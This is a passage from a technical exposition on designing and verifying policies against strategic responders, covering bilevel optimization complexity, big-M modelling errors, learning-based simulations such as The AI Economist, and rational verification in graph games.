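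They tested two versions on 90 random problems with up to 15 customers and 15 periods, using two sizes of enlargement. The better version finished 151 of its 180 runs within ten minutes. The gap between the tariff's guaranteed profit and the upper bound averaged 0.29 per cent and was at most 3.97 per cent. Most runs with 15 customers and 15 periods ran out of time but had still found good tariffs. Nearly all the computing time went into choosing tariffs, and finding the worst response to a given tariff was quick.

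These gaps measure how well the algorithm solved the problem it was given, not whether the range includes what real customers want. A retailer that is unsure can widen the range, but this lowers the profit it can guarantee. If the range is so wide that every possible response is best for some customer in it, the model becomes ordinary worst-case planning.

### Simulated participants

Some researchers let software agents learn how to respond. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues simulated workers who gather materials, trade and build houses, while a planner sets income taxes. Both the workers and the planner learned by trial and error. The learned taxes beat several alternatives, including a formula based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez, on social welfare and the trade-off between equality and productivity. In a much simpler economy, the planner found the tax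 that is optimal in economic theory. The simulated workers also learned to game the tax system, and a model with fixed behaviour would not have shown this.

*LLM Economist* (2025) replaces these agents with language models. The workers have personas based on American census data and decide how much to work, while another model proposes tax rates. In simulations with up to 100 workers, the proposed taxes produced higher total welfare than Saez's formula, measured by the simulated workers' utility functions.

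In both projects, the planner's result depends on how well the workers have learned to respond. Researchers usually stop training when the agents stop improving, but this doesn't prove that the agents are playing best responses. In the 100 MW electricity market, for example, if the large generator starts by offering all 80 MW, it loses €10 an hour for each of the first few megawatts it withholds. An agent that learns by making small changes will go back to 80 MW and stay there. The simulated price is then €20, which appears to be safely within the regulator's limit of €40, but a real firm could find that offering 59 MW raises the price to €60.

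An analyst can look for such failures by training a new agent against the finished policy, or by trying very different actions. If the analyst finds a better response, the simulation was wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. In the electricity market, the analyst can instead determine whether a better response exists by calculating the generator's profit for every possible offer.

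A planner may also do well in a simulation by exploiting the way the agents learn. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies followers that choose actions according to the rewards they have received so far. The leader first rewards one action to raise its average reward, then switches to a policy that benefits the leader but makes that action a poor choice, which the follower takes time to notice. In games that meet certain conditions, the leader earns more in total than it could from any fixed policy against a rational follower. A tax planner trained on slow learners could score well in the same way, but its policy would perform worse once real people had worked it out.

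### Predicting responses without modelling motives

Another approach leaves out payoffs and models only how the data change with the policy, using a function that maps each policy to the data it produces. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced this approach in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their usual example, a bank uses a model to set interest rates, and the rates affect who defaults, which changes the data the model is supposed to predict.

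A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the data it produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other policy does better when each is evaluated on the data it would produce.

The two firms from the first example show the difference between a stable point and an optimal one. Suppose the first firm starts at the Stackelberg solution of 60 units, then repeatedly chooses its best output given its rival's latest output. It first cuts its output to 45, and the rival expands from 30 to 37.5. The first firm then cuts to 41.25, and further updates bring both firms to the Nash equilibrium of 40 units each. At this stable point, the first firm earns 200 less than at the optimal point of 60 units.

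Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the data aren't too sensitive to the policy and the loss function is well behaved. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points are close together. The approach is useful when participants' objectives are unknown, but finding the optimal point requires knowing how the data would change under policies the leader hasn't tried.

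Retraining can also be a poor way to meet a safety specification. Suppose the health ministry in the tobacco example wants a price of at least 55, and each month it sets the state firm's output assuming that the rival will repeat last month's output. It first chooses 25 units, and the price turns out to be 47.5. It then chooses 17.5 units, which gives a price of 51.25, and then 13.75 units, which gives about 53.1. The output approaches 10 units and the price approaches 55, but the price stays below the target every month even though each month's policy passes the ministry's check.

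## How hard it is to compute the best policy

A leader who knows what participants want and how they break ties still has to find the best policy. In the two-target game, the leader can do this by solving two small linear programs. For many larger problems, nobody knows a method that is always fast. The difficulty depends mainly on the kind of problem the follower solves.

### "There is" and "for every"

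Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a delivery company may ask whether any round trip through 50 towns is shorter than 3,000 kilometres. There are about 3 × 10⁶² round trips, but anyone who has found a short enough one can prove that the answer is yes by adding up its distances.

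A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

A leader's question can be harder still. Suppose a road authority sets tolls, and a delivery company then picks its cheapest round trip. The authority asks whether any tolls would bring in €1,000. The answer is yes if, under some tolls, a route that pays €1,000 would cost the company no more than any other route. Listing the tolls and that route doesn't prove the answer is yes, because the company may have a cheaper route.

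The class *Σ2p* ("sigma two p") contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some quickly checkable condition holds?" It is the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. The first level, NP, has only "there is". The third level adds another "there is" after the "for every", and so on.

The hardest problems in Σ2p are *Σ2p-complete*, which means that a computer can quickly translate every other question in the class into them. They almost certainly have no short certificates, for the following reason:

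1. Suppose one Σ2p-complete problem had short, quickly checkable certificates. Through the translation, every question in Σ2p would have them too.
2. Σ2p includes questions with only a "for every" part, such as whether every round trip is longer than 3,000 kilometres. These would also have short certificates.
3. Mathematicians could then replace any "for every" with "there is a certificate". By starting with the innermost one and working outwards, they could reduce a question at any level to a single "there is".
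4. The whole hierarchy would collapse into NP. Nobody has ruled this out, but most researchers think it very unlikely.

This has a practical consequence for mixed-integer linear programs, which standard software can solve. Grüne, Henke and colleagues (2025) note in *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games* that, under such assumptions, a Σ2p-complete problem can't be written as a mixed-integer linear program with only polynomially many variables and constraints, because a solution of the program would be a short certificate.

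### Attackers and patrols

With a single attacker type, the best policy can be found in polynomial time by solving one linear program for each of the attacker's possible actions. According to the survey by Kleinert and colleagues, Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of types, but is NP-hard if the number of types can grow. If each of 20 types can target any of eight terminals, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations of targets.

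The number of ways to place the patrols can also make a security game hard. Coverage probabilities avoid this if each patrol guards one target, but not always if a patrol follows a schedule that covers several. Kleinert and colleagues report what Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr found in 2010 for a single attacker type:

| Targets on one schedule | Interchangeable patrols | Patrols that can cover different things |
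|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

An example shows why the problem gets harder when each schedule covers three targets instead of two. Suppose ten patrols guard 30 targets, each permitted schedule covers three of them, and the defender loses 1 if the attacker finds any target uncovered. The defender can avoid all losses only if ten permitted schedules cover every target exactly once, and deciding whether such schedules exist is NP-complete. If 15 patrols cover two targets each, a computer can quickly determine whether 15 permitted pairs cover all the targets. Air marshals who fly out and back also cover two flights each, but their problem is still one of the NP-hard cases because marshals based in different cities can't fly the same tours.

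An easy game can also become hard when the leader guards against every δ-best response, as in the robust equilibrium of Gan and colleagues. They prove that, unless P = NP, no method can approximate the best policy to any desired accuracy in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the accuracy. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* describes even approximation as hard when there are two followers who respond to each other. The leader then has to search among the followers' Nash equilibria, and finding the best equilibrium of a two-player game is already NP-hard.

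### Followers who solve linear programs

The market operator in the electricity example solves a linear program. Even if the leader's objective and constraints are also linear, the combined problem is NP-hard, because the follower's response can force the leader into yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the leader picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the follower picks the largest y that exceeds neither x nor 1 − x. If the leader must also keep y at zero, x can only be 0 or 1. By using one such pair for each yes-or-no variable, a modeller can express any linear problem with yes-or-no variables, and such problems are NP-hard in general.

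Buchheim (2023) proves in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* that linear bilevel problems belong to NP, having found no published proof. The certificate is a *basis*, which in effect lists the binding constraints in the follower's problem.

In the 100 MW market, for example, one basis has the large generator and the €20 plants at their limits, and the €60 plants supply the rest. If the generator offers x MW, up to 60 MW, this is the cheapest way to meet demand, so the price is €60 and the generator's profit is 50x. In another basis, the €20 plants supply the rest and the €60 plants are idle. This basis applies to offers from 60 to 80 MW, and the profit is 10x. For each basis, finding the best offer is a simple linear program. The hard part is choosing the basis, because the number of bases can grow exponentially with the size of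 the follower's problem.

Buchheim proves the same for the pessimistic version, so problems with a cautious leader and linear followers still have short certificates. The certificate needs one more basis for the leader's objective and two more for each leader constraint that involves the follower's action.

### Followers who make whole-number decisions

Some followers make whole-number decisions, such as whether to turn a power plant on or send a lorry to a town. No basis can then certify the follower's best response, and even checking that a given response is the best one is NP-hard. In their survey, Kleinert and colleagues credit Robert Jeroslow (1985) with proving that the leader's problem is then Σ2p-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in Σ2p, even if every variable is 0 or 1 and every constraint is linear.

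That result is for the general problem. Particular applications could be easier, but Grüne and colleagues show that pricing games usually aren't. In a pricing game, the leader sets the prices of some products, competitors' prices are fixed, and the follower combines products from both to meet its needs. The leader's problem is Σ2p-complete for more than 50 kinds of follower problem, including packing a knapsack, locating facilities and planning a round trip, as in the toll example. If each driver instead takes the cheapest path between two points, which a computer can find quickly, setting the tolls is still NP-hard, but short certificates exist.

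Their proof starts from a puzzle about a logical statement with two groups of variables, a and b. Is there a setting of the a-variables that makes the statement true for every setting of the b-variables? This puzzle is Σ2p-complete. They turn it into a market in which the leader can reach a certain revenue only if the answer is yes. With one variable of each kind, the market works like this:

- The leader sells products T, F and Z, each worth €2 to the customer. Competitors sell O and Y, each of which leaves the customer with a gain of €1.
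- The customer can stay out of the market for a gain of €1. Otherwise it must take exactly one of T, F and O, and exactly one of Z and Y.
- Taking T makes a true, and taking F makes a false. The customer can take O only together with Z.
- The customer can take Y only if it can name a value of b that makes the statement false.

If the statement is "a or b", the answer to the puzzle is yes, because setting a to true makes the statement true whatever b is. The leader charges €1 for T and €2 each for F and Z. A customer who takes T can't make the statement false, so it has to take Z as well. The customer then gains €1 and the leader earns €3. Other choices also give the customer €1, but none gives more, so the leader gets €3 under the optimistic assumption used in the proof.

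If the statement is "a equals b", the answer is no. Whichever value a takes, the customer can choose the opposite value for b and take Y instead of Z. At the same prices, the customer takes T and Y, gains €2 and pays the leader only €1. No other prices earn the leader more than €2. A quick method for telling whether a leader can reach its target in markets like this would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

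The leader's choice of prices corresponds to "there is", and the customer's search for a value of b corresponds to "for every". The market is artificial, but Grüne and colleagues extend the result to knapsacks, round trips and the other problems using known ways to encode logical statements in them.

### A bound that cuts off the true response

When modellers replace a linear follower problem with its optimality conditions, they express each either-or condition with a 0-or-1 switch z and a large constant M:

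- dual variable ≤ M × z
- unused part of the limit ≤ M × (1 − z).

This works only if M is at least as large as the values these quantities need to take. In the 100 MW market, the dual variable on the large generator's capacity is the price minus its cost of €10, and it has to reach 50 for the model to include the generator's best offer of 59 MW. If the modeller sets M = 20 for the dual variables, the model can't represent a price above €30 while the large generator is selling, so it excludes every offer below 60 MW. The best remaining offer is the tie at exactly 60 MW, and the software reports a price of €30.

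A regulator with a price limit of €40 would approve the market based on this result, although the real price will be €60. Solving the operator's problem again at the reported offer wouldn't reveal the mistake, because €30 is a possible price at 60 MW. The mistake is that the model leaves out the generator's better offers.

The error can also be that a reported solution contains a response that isn't a best response, as Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019) point out in *There's No Free Lunch*. Modellers often choose M by rule of thumb, commonly setting it to a million.

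A huge M can leave the condition unenforced, because software usually accepts a switch as 0 if it is within a small tolerance, such as 0.00001. If M is a million, a switch that counts as 0 can still let a dual variable reach 10.

Buchheim shows that a modeller can quickly compute an M that is certainly large enough, although it may be hard to tell whether a particular M is. In *There's No Free Lunch*, Kleinert and colleagues had concluded that there was no hope of an efficient general way to verify or compute a correct M. They had proved that neither of two sufficient tests for whether a given M is large enough can be carried out in polynomial time unless P = NP, but this doesn't rule out computing a correct M efficiently.

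His method uses a standard bound on the corners of a linear program. With m equations and whole-number data, no coordinate of a corner exceeds m! × b × aᵐ⁻¹, where b is the largest number on the right-hand side and a is the largest coefficient. For 20 equations with numbers up to 100, this is about 2 × 10⁵⁸. A computer can calculate that number quickly, but ordinary solvers work with about 16 significant digits and couldn't use it. The correction matters for the theory, but *There's No Free Lunch* still gives the right practical advice, which is to derive M from knowledge of the problem or use a method that doesn't need it. In the 100 MW market the price never has to exceed €60, so M = 50 is enough for the dual variables.

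### Branching

*Branch-and-bound* methods can avoid using M. The software first drops the requirement that the follower respond optimally, which gives a bound on how well the leader can do. It then finds an optimality condition that the solution violates and splits the problem into two branches, one where the dual variable is zero and one where the constraint binds. It repeats this on each branch and discards any that can't beat the best valid solution so far. *Branch-and-cut* also adds inequalities that remove invalid solutions without removing valid ones. If the software finishes, the answer is optimal up to rounding error, but the number of branches can grow exponentially.

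Whole-number followers need more care because a familiar shortcut fails. In ordinary optimization, ignoring the whole-number requirement can only improve the result, so it gives a valid limit. A small example by Moore and Bard, which Kleinert and colleagues include in their survey, shows that this isn't true with a follower. The leader chooses x to maximize x + 10y, and the follower then chooses the smallest y that satisfies

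- 20y − 25x ≤ 30
- x + 2y ≤ 10
- 2x − y ≤ 15
- 2x + 10y ≥ 15.

With whole numbers, the leader's best choice is x = 2. The follower then needs y to be at least 1.1, so it rounds up to 2, and the leader gets 22. If both players can choose fractions, the follower no longer rounds up, and the leader's best result is 18, at x = 8 and y = 1. Software that treated 18 as an upper limit on the whole-number result would discard the true solution. Two of the three standard rules for discarding branches fail in whole-number bilevel problems, so software for these problems requires different rules.

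### Following the gradient

*First-order* methods start from some policy and repeatedly change it in the direction that improves the leader's result fastest. They use only first derivatives, so each step takes little computation even with many variables. Applying them is difficult because the leader's result depends on the followers' equilibrium, which changes with the policy.

*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) gives an algorithm that alternates between improving the followers' choices until they are close to an equilibrium and adjusting the leader's policy. To adjust the policy, it uses a penalty on the followers' remaining mistakes to estimate how the equilibrium will move. With k followers, the number of derivative calculations grows at most in proportion to k²/ε⁶⁺ᵃ, where ε is the permitted error and a can be any small positive number. Halving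 ε therefore multiplies this bound by at least 64.

The method finds an ε-*stationary* point, where the leader's gradient is at most ε and no follower could gain more than ε by changing its action. This point may be far from the best policy. In the 100 MW market, for example, a gradient method that starts at 80 MW would stay there, like the simulated generator that learned by making small changes. For linear bilevel problems, even checking whether a policy is the best among nearby policies is NP-hard.

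Niu and colleagues also assume smooth costs and *strong monotonicity*, a condition that gives the followers exactly one equilibrium for every policy. These assumptions exclude whole-number decisions and games with several equilibria, such as the market with four small generators.

### When the follower's problem is only nearly solved

Numerical software stops when its answer is close enough, which usually does little harm in ordinary optimization. In a bilevel problem, solving the follower's problem only approximately can make the leader's result meaningless, because a response that is nearly best for the follower may give the leader a very different outcome from the best response.

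Suppose software for the two-target game accepts any response within δ of the attacker's best. To predict an attack on B, it now needs only 3c ≥ 6(1 − c) − δ, so it can reduce the coverage of A to (6 − δ)/9:

| Tolerance δ | Coverage of A that the software selects | Reported loss | Loss when the attacker plays his best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6556 | 0.656 | 3.444 |
| 0.01 | 0.6656 | 0.666 | 3.344 |
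| 0.001 | 0.6666 | 0.667 | 3.334 |

Improving the accuracy a hundredfold barely changes the actual loss, because the optimizer pushes the policy to the edge of what the tolerance allows, where the attacker strictly prefers A. The reported loss is also slightly lower than the true optimum of 0.667, so no real schedule can achieve it.

One remedy is to apply the tolerance in the other direction, as in a robust equilibrium, so that B must be better than A by at least δ. The other is to hold the final policy fixed and solve the follower's problem again, as accurately as possible, to find out what the policy actually achieves. This calculation should cover all tied responses if the specification has to hold for each of them.

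Sinha uses the second remedy for risk-averse followers. His gradient method smooths the follower's problem so that the follower's response has a derivative. With a final smoothing setting of 10⁻⁶ and 400 possible actions, the smoothed response leaves the follower at most 0.000006 worse off. The algorithm then recomputes the response without smoothing and uses it to calculate the leader's reported result. In these games the response is unique and changes continuously, so as the smoothing shrinks, its effect on the leader's result shrinks too. But the guarantee that the policy is close to optimal requires at least one run of the gradient method to reach the overall best policy for the smoothed game, which the method does not ensure.

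### Problem sizes and running times

Software for linear bilevel problems has improved a great deal. According to the survey by Kleinert and colleagues, the largest problems solved by 1992 had 250 leader variables, 150 follower variables and 150 follower constraints. In 2020, Kleinert and Schmidt tested newer methods on 1,077 linear problems with up to several thousand variables and constraints at each level, and solved 1,051 of them within an hour each. Branching without M was about as fast as the big-M method once they added an extra inequality at the start, so avoiding the risk of a wrong M need not take much longer.

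Sinha gives more recent figures for a harder kind of follower. He generated security games with 40 to 400 targets, half as many patrols as targets, and 50 to 200 possible states of the world. On a laptop, he compared ten runs of his gradient method with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, applied to an exact formulation. The gradient method finished much sooner on the small and medium games. On the largest games both reached the one-hour limit, and neither consistently found better policies, although Gurobi's results varied more. These times are a poor guide to ordinary security games, where the attacker's best response can always be a single target.

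### What the hardness results leave open

An NP-hardness proof shows that, unless P = NP, no method solves every instance quickly. The hard instances often encode logical puzzles or awkward networks, and a real tariff or patrol schedule may not resemble them. Scheduling air marshals is NP-hard in general, yet the air marshal service has used software to do it since 2009. The share of test problems a method solves is weaker evidence that real problems can be solved, because researchers choose some test problems that they expect to be able to solve.

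Some hardness results also concern a precision that few policy-makers need. Sinha proves that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard when the follower is risk-averse. The constants in his proof imply that this applies to errors up to about 0.000025 on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy within 0.01 of the best might be much easier to find, and the payoffs in most models are far less accurate than that.

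A safe policy need not be the best one. In the two-target game, any coverage of A above 2/3 and up to 0.8 keeps the expected loss within the limit of 0.8. A police officer could find such a schedule by trial and error, and so could a gradient method or an AI system without any guarantee of its own. How the schedule was found doesn't matter as long as someone can then check it. Checking a fixed policy requires no search over policies, only an analysis of the followers' responses, which the next section examines.

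In the worst case, finding any safe policy is as hard as finding the best one. This follows from Buchheim's observation that, in a linear bilevel problem, deciding whether some policy achieves a given result is the same as deciding whether any policy is feasible, because the modeller can add the required result as a constraint. The search is likely to be easy if many policies meet the specification, but it can be very hard if only a few do. If a method without guarantees finds nothing, the policy-maker still doesn't know whether a safe policy exists.

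## Proving that a given policy is safe for every modelled response

Given a proposed policy x, the verifier must show that the specification G(x, y) ≤ 0 holds for every y in the response set. Because the policy is fixed, only the "for every" part of the leader's question remains, and the verifier can settle it by searching for a counterexample, a response that the model allows but that violates the specification.

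### A follower with a linear problem

Suppose the follower solves a linear program, and the specification sets a limit on some weighted sum of the follower's choices. The verifier then needs two linear programs:

1. Find the lowest cost v that the follower can achieve under x.
2. Among all follower plans that cost at most v, find the one with the highest value of the weighted sum.

If that value is within the limit, the specification holds for every best response, including tied ones. Both steps take polynomial time, whereas finding the best policy for the same kind of follower is NP-hard. A specification with several limits requires running step 2 once for each limit.

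The dual variables of the second program also provide a certificate, which anyone can check by multiplying and adding, without trusting the software that produced it. Take the two-target game with the patrol at A three quarters of the time (c = 0.75), and let a be the probability that the attacker goes to A. Then

- the attacker's expected payoff is 1.5a + 2.25(1 − a) = 2.25 − 0.75a
- the defender's expected loss is 2.5a + 0.75(1 − a) = 0.75 + 1.75a.

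Combining these gives

loss = 0.75 + 7/3 × (2.25 − attacker's payoff).

The attacker can get 2.25 by going to B, so any best response gives him at least that much. The bracket is then at most zero, so the loss is at most 0.75. The number 7/3 is the certificate, and it is also how much the defender's loss grows for each unit of payoff the attacker gives up by mistake.

### A follower who makes whole-number decisions

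When the follower plans a round trip or switches power plants on and off, even finding its lowest cost is NP-hard. The verifier can still check whether the policy is safe with a limited number of calls to a solver for NP problems.

Suppose a road authority has fixed its tolls, and a delivery company will take its cheapest round trip. The specification is that no lorry passes a certain school. If every route costs a whole number of euros below 1,024, the verifier can find the lowest cost with ten solver queries of the form "is there a round trip that costs at most €512?", each of which halves the remaining range. One more query checks whether any round trip past the school costs no more than the cheapest one. If none does, the tolls are safe. Otherwise, the solver returns such a route as a counterexample.

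The number of questions grows with the number of digits in the costs, so it is polynomial in the size of the problem. In practice, the verifier would run a mixed-integer solver twice, once to find the lowest cost and once to look for a violation. Choosing the tolls is Σ2p-complete for this kind of follower, so checking them is almost certainly easier, but still hard. If the solver finds no violation, there is generally no short certificate to confirm that result.

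### A larger set that contains every best response

The proof for the patrol used the fact that the attacker can get 2.25. It never used the fact that he can't get more. This suggests a shortcut that works for any follower:

1. Find any plan ŷ that the follower could carry out under x. It need not be the best one.
2. The follower's lowest cost can't exceed the cost of ŷ, so every best response costs no more than ŷ.
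3. The set of all feasible plans that cost no more than ŷ therefore contains every best response.
4. If the specification holds throughout this larger set, it holds for every best response.

Suppose the verifier finds a route along the ring road that costs €640, and can show that every round trip past the school costs at least €650. The tolls are then safe, and the verifier doesn't need to find the company's cheapest route.

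The shortcut can reject a safe policy. If the cheapest route costs €610 and avoids the school, and the cheapest route past the school costs €630, the tolls are safe. The check based on the €640 route still fails, because the route past the school costs less than €640. The verifier can try again with a cheaper route that avoids the school, and one that costs €620 is good enough.

A proof over the larger set also covers some mistakes by the participant. If ŷ costs €30 more than the best plan, the set contains every plan within €30 of the best, which makes it a set of δ-best responses with δ = 30. The proof covers these plans even if the verifier doesn't know the size of the gap. Using the cost of an actual plan as the limit also protects against rounding errors. A solver may report an optimal cost slightly below what any feasible plan can achieve, and using that cost as the limit could exclude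 the true response.

To show that every route past the school costs at least €650, the verifier will often drop the whole-number requirement and solve a linear program. This is sound because it only adds plans to the set. But ŷ must satisfy all the original requirements, including the whole-number one. In Moore and Bard's example, the leader chooses x = 2 and the follower wants the smallest whole number y between 1.1 and 4, so the true response is 2. If the verifier uses ŷ = 1.1, the set contains only y = 1.1, and a specification of y ≤ 1.5 passes although the follower will break it. With ŷ = 3, which meets the original requirements, the set runs from 1.1 to 3 and the specification correctly fails. A specification of y ≤ 2.5, which the policy does meet, also fails with ŷ = 3 but passes once the verifier finds ŷ = 2.

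### How the response set changes the verdict

The verdict depends more on the response set than on the algorithm. The table applies several response sets to the two-target game, where the specification requires an expected loss of at most 0.8.

| Responses in the set | Schedules that pass | What the proof assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack | None | Nothing |
| δ-best responses, δ = 0.9 | c above 0.767 and up to 0.8 | He never picks a target that is worse for him by more than 0.9 |
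| δ-best responses, δ = 0.3 | c above 0.70 and up to 0.8 | The same, with 0.3 |
| All best responses | c above 0.667 and up to 0.8 | He never makes a mistake |
| Best responses with favourable ties | c from 0.667 to 0.8 | He never makes a mistake and does the defender a favour at a tie |

No schedule passes in the first row, because the lowest worst-case loss is 10/11, or about 0.91. In general, some schedule passes as long as δ is below 1.2. Each set in the table contains the sets below it, so a proof for one row also holds for the rows below. More policies pass with a smaller set, but the proof then relies on a stronger assumption.

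Giving up caution helps much more at some steps than at others. Giving up the first row's complete caution makes the specification achievable, but going from δ = 0.3 to δ = 0 only adds schedules with c between 0.667 and 0.70, which lower the predicted loss by at most 0.03. Assuming favourable ties adds a single schedule, c = 2/3, under which the defender loses 3.33 if the attacker picks the other target.

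The frozen model, in which every attack comes at A, doesn't fit into this sequence. The schedules that pass under it are those with c of at least 0.92. The attacker's best response to each of them is B, which the model leaves out, and none of them passes in any row of the table.

A verifier can report the largest δ that a policy tolerates instead of a pass or a fail. This value is highest at c = 0.8, but that schedule leaves no margin for error in how the patrol carries it out. A policy-maker might prefer c = 0.78, which tolerates any δ below 1.02 and stays 0.02 under the loss limit.

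The bound on what participants give up has to hold for each response separately. An analyst who studies past behaviour may find only that participants give up 0.3 *on average*, which is a much weaker fact. At c = 0.75, attackers give up 0.3 on average if 40 per cent of them go to A and each of those gives up 0.75. The defender's loss is then 1.45. The certificate from the linear program correctly bounds the loss in this case at 0.75 plus 7/3 times the average sacrifice, so the schedule meets the limit of 0.8 only if that average is at most about 0.02.

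### Policies that unfold over time

In the examples so far, the follower responds once. Many policies instead react to what participants do, and the participants then react to the policy again. Computer scientists model such interactions as games on graphs. Each point of the graph is a situation and belongs to one participant, who chooses which arrow to follow to the next situation. A play is an endless path through the graph, and each participant has preferences over plays.

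*Rational verification* means checking that a specification holds on every path that can result when the participants pursue their own goals. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, study the case where a leader's policy is fixed in advance. The policy is a machine with limited memory that chooses the leader's next move based on what has happened so far. They combine this machine with the game's graph, so that the leader has no choices left, and check whether every equilibrium among the followers satisfies the specification.

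They give three reasonable definitions of a rational response between them and Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022), in *Pareto-Rational Verification*:

- In a *Nash* response, no follower could do better by changing its own plan alone.
- In a *subgame-perfect* response, this is also true after every possible history, including ones that the plans never lead to.
- A *Pareto-optimal* response is one that the followers can't improve for any of their goals without doing worse on another.

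A small market shows how the definitions differ. It has the same structure as an example from Brice and colleagues, but different payoffs. A regulator gives a licence to any firm that applies. As long as the entrant stays out, the incumbent earns 2 a year and the entrant earns nothing. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can tolerate it, and each earns 1 a year. The incumbent can also start a price war, after which both earn nothing for ever. Each firm cares about its own long-run average profit, and the regulator's specification is that the market ends up with two profitable firms.

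| Responses checked | Licences only | Licences and a ban on price wars |
|---|---|---|
| Every path | Fails | Fails |
| Nash | Fails | Passes |
| Subgame-perfect | Passes | Passes |
| Pareto-optimal | Fails | Fails |

The first policy fails the Nash check because the incumbent can threaten a price war. If the entrant believes the threat, it stays out, and neither firm would gain by changing only its own plan. But the threat isn't credible, since an incumbent that faced a rival would earn 1 by tolerating it and nothing by fighting. The subgame-perfect check excludes such threats, so the policy passes that check. A regulator who isn't sure that entrants will ignore the threat can ban price wars, and the policy then passes the Nash check too.

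The ban doesn't help with the Pareto check. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, each gets 1, so neither outcome is better for both firms. An investor who owns both firms may well keep the entrant out.

In *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (Bruyère and Raskin, 2024), Nash equilibrium describes independent, selfish participants, while Pareto-optimality describes participants who can cooperate and agree on trade-offs. Neither check is always stricter. Suppose both tobacco firms from the first example are private and free to choose their output. The Nash price is 40, but every Pareto-optimal outcome has a total output of 60 units and a price of 60. The health ministry's target price of at least 55 therefore fails the Nash check and passes the Pareto check, while a consumer agency's price limit of 50 would pass the Nash check and fail the Pareto check.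 If the verifier doesn't know whether the firms will collude, the policy has to pass both.

All of these checks except the first also assume that participants know a lot. Nakanishi, Takata and Seki (2024), in *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games*, object that a Nash equilibrium requires everyone to know everyone else's strategy. They assume only that participants are rational, know this about each other, know that they know it, and so on. Two drivers who each guess wrongly which side the other will choose can both be rational in this sense. The response set is therefore larger, and the paper's upper bound on the difficulty of the check is much higher than the one for Nash equilibrium.

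### Certificates for several goals

The Pareto version suits a group of participants whose goals the verifier can list but can't weigh against each other. Bruyère and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a crossing with two other cars and three traffic lights. The car crosses when its light is green and the way is clear, and the specification is that it eventually gets across without an accident. If the lights could do anything, the policy would fail, because two conflicting lights might turn green together. But the rest of the traffic has goals: that no car waits forever, that the first of the other cars goes before the second, that the second goes before the first, and that several cars cross at once. Only two combinations of these goals are Pareto-optimal, and the self-driving car gets across safely in both.

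With a single follower cost, one feasible plan was enough to define a larger set that contains every best response. With several goals, the verifier needs a list of outcomes that the followers can achieve. The policy is safe if every path that breaks the specification is worse for the followers than some outcome on the list, meaning that it achieves fewer of their goals and none that the listed outcome lacks. Bruyère and colleagues prove that such a list exists exactly when the policy is safe, and they build it as follows:

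1. Look for a path that breaks the specification and that no outcome on the list beats. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Look for a path that the followers like better and that satisfies the specification. If there is none, the policy is unsafe.
3. Otherwise, add the better outcome to the list and start again.

The list can be far shorter than the full set of Pareto-optimal outcomes. In tests on random graphs of size 500, safe policies with 15 follower goals had 1,407 Pareto-optimal outcomes on average, but the certificates needed only 43.

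The same method can't directly check a policy that leaves some choices open, such as a patrol schedule that officers may override. For such policies, Bruyère and colleagues define a *universal* version of the problem, in which every way of filling in those choices must pass. This version is harder in general, but it lets a verifier approve a rule together with the discretion it allows. In the airport example, a schedule that is safe only if nobody overrides it would fail.

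### Complexity over time

Rational verification is hardest when participants' goals are statements in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a language for claims such as "every request for emergency heating eventually succeeds". Checking an LTL specification without assuming that anyone is rational needs only a polynomial amount of memory. Rational verification with Nash equilibria is *2EXPTIME-complete*, so the time needed can grow with the problem's size n like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which has 309 digits when n = 10.

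Simpler goals make the problem much easier. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, consider participants who maximize a long-run average payoff, and participants whose goals belong to GR(1), a part of LTL for statements of the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening". They ask whether *some* equilibrium satisfies a specification:

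| Participants' goals | Specification | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | Complete for polynomial memory (PSPACE) |
| Average payoff | LTL | Complete for polynomial memory (PSPACE) |
| Average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial time for a fixed number of participants |

A safety check has to cover every equilibrium, so the verifier checks whether some equilibrium satisfies the negation of the specification. For the first three rows of the table, this is as hard as checking whether some equilibrium satisfies the specification itself. The last two results don't carry over automatically, because the negation of a GR(1) formula usually isn't a GR(1) formula.

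For economic policies, the results on average payoffs are encouraging. If the specification is that the leader's own average payoff exceeds some threshold, Brice and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-complete, so every unsafe policy has a short proof that it is unsafe. Other natural goals are harder to check. If later payoffs count for less than earlier ones, as economists usually assume, a program can eventually confirm any safe policy, but nobody knows whether some program could also reject every unsafe one. If followers need to keep a store of money or fuel from running out, and their responses are Nash, a program can eventually find the flaw in any unsafe policy, but no program can confirm every safe one.

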